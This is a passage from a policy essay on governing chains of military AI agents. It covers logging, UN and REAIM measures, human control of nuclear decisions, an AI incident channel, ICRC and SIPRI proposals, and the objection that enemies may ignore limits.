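A supplier with full access to its own model's traffic still wouldn't see the whole chain. Suppose one company's language model writes "possible launcher, one image" and another company's orchestrator shortens this to "launcher". Cleared staff from the first company could read their model's message and find nothing wrong with it. Staff from the second could see both versions but might not have the image. Only the government can give one person access to the image and both versions of the message. Contracts can therefore require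 a supplier to support logs and labels, but the armed force, or an inspector it lets in, must check the exchanges.

### Measures between states

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, by 159 votes to 2. It covers more than autonomous weapons, and affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. A second resolution a year later arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026. Neither resolution binds states or mentions information sharing between models, but they give diplomats a place to raise the subject.

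Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) on 4 and 5 February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the summit's declaration, which supports human responsibility, clear chains of command and testing, but the United States and China did not. According to SIPRI, one panel discussed what agentic AI means for international security and another discussed how to sustain human agency. SIPRI and the University of Southern Denmark have produced a toolkit to help governments, developers and users keep people in control of the use of force.

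Those two governments have agreed on one narrow point. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's text for the 2027 act would similarly prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Both limits apply only to the final decision. If one image were misread and three other models repeated the error, an AI agent could still tell a president that missiles were on their way.

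The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further by committing the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warnings as well as launches. A 2024 White House framework repeated the commitment, but NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind that framework, along with associated guidance. It is unclear whether the current administration accepts the 2022 commitment.

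In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help in the earlier border crisis, where a misread photograph of a fuel truck led one side to move its missiles. But that side would have to discover the error before reporting it, and its rival would have to believe the explanation. A log of the exchange would help the first side find the error, but it would do much less to convince the rival, because neither government is likely to show the other its targeting records.

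### Proposals for limits, and the enemy who ignores them

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has called since 2021 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. It would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons, where and when they operate, and the situations in which forces may use them. For decision-support software, the ICRC asks only that it help people make the judgements the law requires without replacing them. The treaty proposal is precise, but a chain of agents that advises an officer would fall under the decision-support advice instead, which would be hard to enforce.

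SIPRI's researchers propose joint testing and a "social contract" of behavioural norms for how agents deal with one another. They suggest the International Telecommunication Union and the network of national AI safety institutes as coordinators, but they haven't yet written the norms. One norm could require an agent to pass on any uncertainty attached to the information it receives. Allies could agree on that for a coalition orchestrator without waiting for a treaty, though commercial standards bodies have no authority over targeting.

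The common objection to such limits is that they bind only those who comply. Bondar and Mande write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement, and that indefinite caution is "not a neutral posture". The objection is stronger because compliance is hard to verify. Unlike missile silos, which satellites can count, outsiders have no way to check whether an orchestrator keeps its labels or an officer reads them.

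The objection is strong against limits that slow a force's response. If one side needs ten minutes of human authorisation before it can intercept a missile that arrives in five, it cannot stop the missile, which greatly helps its enemy. The objection is much weaker against a rule that every message must carry its source and date. A force that ignores this rule gains little, because it saves almost no time and bases more of its decisions on old or copied reports.

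Article 51 of Additional Protocol I provides that one side's violations don't release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. A party to the Protocol must therefore do everything feasible to verify its targets, even if its enemy doesn't check any of its own.
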